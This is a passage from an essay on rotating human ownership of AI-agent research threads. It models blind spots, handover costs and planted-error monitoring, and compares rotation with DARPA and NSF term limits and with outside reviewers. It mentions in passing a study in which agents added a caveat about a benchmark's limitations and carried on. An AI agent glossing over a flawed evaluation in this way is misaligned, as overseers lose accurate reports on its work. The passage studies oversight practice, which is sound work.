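| Growth of blind spots per week | Best term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 77 weeks | 8% |
| 0.25 percentage points | 49 weeks | 12% |
| 1 percentage point | 24 weeks | 24% |
| 4 percentage points | 12 weeks | 49% |

The evidence doesn't settle which row applies. Luchins's volunteers became fixated within a few problems, which suggests a high rate, but the largest American study of audit partners found no decline over five years, which suggests a rate close to zero. If owners judge a thread better the longer they have it, b is negative and the group should never rotate them.

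The six researchers could at least rule out the extremes by planting errors. If an owner's miss rate rose by four percentage points a week, the owner would miss an extra 96% of errors after 24 weeks, and a handful of planted errors would reveal this. Rises of 0.25 points and one point a week would lead to an extra 6% and 24%, and telling those two apart would take dozens of planted errors.

The model also assumes that the new owner arrives without blind spots. If everyone in the group shares half of the blind spots, rotation can remove only the other half. The best term then rises from 24 weeks to 35.

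### When agents do months of work in one term

Chen's agents tried about 150 methods in two days. At that pace, they would try more than 12,000 in 24 weeks. If an owner's blind spots grow with the number of results they read, and not with time, the best term is shorter when agents work faster. If agents work four times as fast, b rises from 0.01 to 0.04 and the best term falls to 12 weeks.

But the new owner then has more history to learn. If ramp-up and handover also take four times as long, the best term returns to 24 weeks and the average loss reaches 98%. The model's linear assumptions are too crude for that figure to be reliable. But when agents produce work much faster than people can learn it, no rotation schedule will help, and the group has to slow the agents down or give each owner fewer threads.

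The time a new owner needs to get up to speed will probably grow more slowly than the agents' output, because the owner doesn't have to read 500 minor variations on one method. The list of abandoned approaches in the handover note would replace much of that reading.

### Twelve threads and one short one

If all twelve threads have 24-week terms, the group has one handover every two weeks. Each researcher takes over a thread every 12 weeks and spends four of those weeks learning it. At any time, about two of the twelve threads have an owner who doesn't yet fully understand them.

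A thread that will finish in ten weeks should keep its owner. With b at 0.01, this owner loses half a week of judgment to blind spots over the thread. Changing owners after five weeks would save a quarter of a week but use up about three weeks.

The formula for T also overstates the case for rotation in somewhat longer threads, because it assumes that a thread never ends. A single handover halfway through a thread of N weeks saves bN²/4 weeks of judgment. With the same numbers as before, this exceeds the three weeks lost to the handover only if the thread lasts more than about 35 weeks. A 30-week thread should therefore have one owner throughout, even though the formula gives a best term of 24 weeks. Since research threads last days to months, most would never change hands on a schedule. The group would lose less time by moving people between subjects when one thread ends and another begins.

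### Choosing the moment

With a fixed term, owners know in advance when they will hand over a thread, so nobody mistakes the change for a punishment. They also expect a successor, which made the loan officers in Hertzberg's study more candid. However, the handover date may fall in the middle of an experiment that only the current owner understands well.

Rotating at milestones avoids this. A good time is about four weeks before an expensive decision, such as whether to try a method from a small model on a much larger one. This gives the new owner time to learn enough to make the decision. The new owner may also find it easier to say no, like the students in Staw's experiment who had inherited a failing choice. The current owner can often delay a milestone, so the group could also set a latest date and let the owner choose a convenient point in the month before it.

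Warning signs can also prompt a change of owner, as in Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant errors, but even attentive owners miss some errors by chance. Suppose a colleague plants four errors a month, an attentive owner has an 80% chance of catching each one, and an owner who misses two or more loses the thread. The attentive owner then has an 18% chance of losing it each month and a 70% chance of losing it within six months. Planting four more errors after a failed test, and replacing the owner only if they miss two or more again, reduces the six-month risk to 18%. But an owner who has deteriorated to catching only half of the errors would then keep the thread in 53% of months.

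Planted errors also test owners only on the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant. An owner may become good at spotting swapped labels and still never question the benchmark. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. They also propose watching for a less intrusive sign, an owner who spends less and less time on reviews but approves just as much. A missed error or a hurried review is a good reason to talk to the owner, but not enough reason to take the thread away. The colleague who planted the errors must remove them, or another thread may build on a false result.

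The group should stagger changes of ownership, whatever prompts them. Members of the National Science Board, which helps oversee the US National Science Foundation, serve six-year terms that end at different times, so experienced members normally remain when others leave. Staggering protects only against scheduled departures. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed all 22 members at once, as AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026) reports. A research group can likewise lose several owners at once if a competitor hires them, so it needs deputies as well as a staggered schedule.

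Promoting the deputy is the least disruptive kind of rotation. If a deputy needs one week to ramp up instead of four, and the handover takes half a week, the best average loss in the model falls from 24.5% to 14%, with a term of 14 weeks. But a deputy who has listened to the owner every week has probably adopted some of the owner's assumptions. If each deputy starts with half the blind spots of the owner they replace, the best average loss rises back to 24.5%, with a handover every eight weeks. Promoting the deputy is therefore a good choice when an owner suddenly resigns, but a poor one when the group wants a fresh look.

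### Limited terms at DARPA

Research funders have long capped the time people spend in charge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the American military. Its programme managers plan the research, set its milestones and typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. According to its archive of past programmes, DARPA has about 100 managers for roughly 250 programmes, or 2.5 each, which is close to the group's two threads per researcher.

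DARPA lists limited tenure, and the urgency it creates, among the most important causes of its own success. It also lists a sense of mission, trust and autonomy, and tolerance of failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a similar combination of limited terms and freedom to take risks. Because DARPA's managers get all of these together, we can't tell from its record how much the limited terms contribute.

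Urgency may also help a funder of bold projects more than it helps someone checking results. If the owner of the cheating thread wants a success before leaving, they have a reason to accept a drop in cheating without asking what else could explain it.

The drawbacks are easier to see. DARPA warns readers of its archive that the people who ran a programme may no longer be available to answer questions about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that DARPA treats getting its technology into military use as a secondary priority and leaves it to programme managers, who get little training for it. GAO did not blame short terms, but a manager who expects to leave before anyone uses the technology may not make this work a priority either.

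DARPA's programmes last three to five years on average, about as long as many of its managers stay, so many managers can presumably lead a programme from start to finish before leaving. DARPA is therefore a better precedent for giving each new thread a new owner than for replacing owners partway through.

### Temporary staff at the National Science Foundation

NSF, which funds research at American universities, is a closer precedent because its temporary staff, called rotators, join work that is already under way. Most are academics who remain employees of their universities and come for up to two years, which NSF can extend to four. Others come for one year, which NSF can extend to two. According to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), 178 of NSF's 506 programme directors in 2016 were rotators. Like their permanent colleagues, they review proposals, choose outside experts and recommend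 what to fund.

NSF wants rotators for their fresh perspectives and close connections to current research, but it has acknowledged that constant turnover makes smooth transitions difficult. One permanent programme director told GAO about a rotator who became an executive without a permanent colleague as a partner. The rotator had a lot to learn and didn't know the agency's history, which caused inefficiencies throughout the first year. This is only one person's recollection, but a year is half of a normal two-year assignment.

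NSF often avoids this by pairing rotators with permanent staff. In November 2017, six of its seven scientific directorates had a rotator as head and a permanent employee as deputy. The group could copy this on a long thread by changing the owner and keeping the deputy, who remembers why earlier owners rejected certain benchmarks. The deputy should not become the next owner, or the fresh perspective would disappear.

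Rotation also costs money. NSF's inspector general testified that the rotators it examined cost an average of over $36,000 more a year than permanent employees would have. In its 2013 audit, the inspector general's office also noted that NSF had put nobody in charge of measuring the rotators' impact. Five years later, GAO found that NSF still had not fully evaluated the results. NSF explained that rotators work so closely with permanent staff that it is hard to evaluate them separately.

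*Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), NSF's response to GAO, found that rotators came from more states and more kinds of institution than before, and that since the 2019 financial year they had cost less than comparable permanent staff. The cost comparison covered only salaries and benefits, leaving out some costs of permanent staff as well as rotators' living allowances and research travel, which GAO put at about $4.2 million in 2017. More importantly, the study did not examine whether rotators chose better research or noticed mistakes their colleagues had missed. That is the benefit that matters most for a research thread, and NSF has not measured it after decades of rotation.

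In May 2025, NSF decided to cut its temporary workforce from 368 people to 70, according to E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. The memo announcing this also included large cuts to senior permanent posts, so the decision doesn't show that rotation had failed. The American Institute of Physics notes that rotators can't carry out performance reviews because they are not federal employees. A temporary leader may therefore have less authority than the title suggests.

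The comparison with NSF also makes rotation within a small group look better than it is, because NSF's rotators come from other institutions, while the six researchers share many blind spots.

### The same benefits without a transfer

One objection to rotation is that the group can get each of its benefits without changing owners. For a fresh look at the cheating thread, it can ask a researcher from another group to spend two days with the benchmark's raw questions and the models' answers. To spread knowledge of the thread, it can have a deputy follow the work and question the deputy about it every month. Having a deputy also keeps the thread from depending on a single owner.

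Expecting a successor makes owners candid about their doubts, but so does expecting a colleague to read their files and find the flaws, even if that colleague never takes over. Somebody who did not choose the benchmark can decide whether the thread continues, which reduces the temptation to defend an old decision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the person overseeing an AI's output should not benefit from its approval. They also propose regular audits of past decisions and a second review before important actions. A tired owner can take a break or do some work by hand.

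All of these measures keep the person who knows the thread best in place, and they are easier to adjust than a rotation schedule. If the group worries about a new evaluator, it can call in an expert on evaluators this week. Under a rotation schedule, it might wait five months for a successor, who would then need four weeks to understand the problem.

In the model, outside reviews do better than rotation if each one removes more than about 44% of the owner's blind spots. This assumes that a reviewer spends two days on the thread every 12 weeks, which counts as a loss of 0.4 weeks. If each review removes two thirds of the blind spots, the average loss settles at about 15%, compared with 24.5% for rotation. If each removes only a quarter, it settles at 45%. The comparison favors rotation because it still assumes that a new owner arrives with no blind spots.

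Defenders of rotation can reply that reviewers rarely look so closely. A reviewer is finished after two days and won't have to explain the result if it later turns out to be false. Many reviewers at the software company that He and colleagues studied approved changes without comment. A deputy can also stop following a thread without anyone noticing for months, because the owner handles every problem. A new owner has a stronger reason to study the benchmark, because colleagues will soon ask them to defend it.

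A new owner can also act on what they find, while a reviewer can only object. An owner who is attached to the benchmark can add a sentence about its limitations and carry on, as the agents did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues.

This reply is strong when the reviewer or deputy holds the role in name only, but a new owner may also sign off on a thread without reading it. The group can give its reviewers and deputies more responsibility without permanently transferring ownership. It could require reviewers to write down what they checked and what they would need to see before trusting the result, and to explain themselves if they missed something obvious. If a reviewer finds a serious flaw, the group could require the owner to test the objection before the agents continue.

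Deputies could take charge of threads for short periods. Since the 1990s, American bank regulators have advised that employees in sensitive posts spend at least two consecutive weeks a year away from their duties, partly because the person hiding a fraud often has to be present every day to keep it hidden. A research group could use an owner's two-week holiday to test a deputy. During that time, the deputy is responsible for the cheating thread, controls its agents and presents its results to the group. If the deputy can't explain the benchmark, the group finds out, and the owner can teach them after returning.

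An outside reviewer and a deputy who sometimes takes charge are therefore probably better than a planned transfer for a thread that will last less than about eight months. They may also be better for longer threads, but then the group should check that the reviews lead to changes. If an owner twice refuses to test a reasonable objection to the benchmark, the group should give the thread to someone who will, even if the owner's term has months left.
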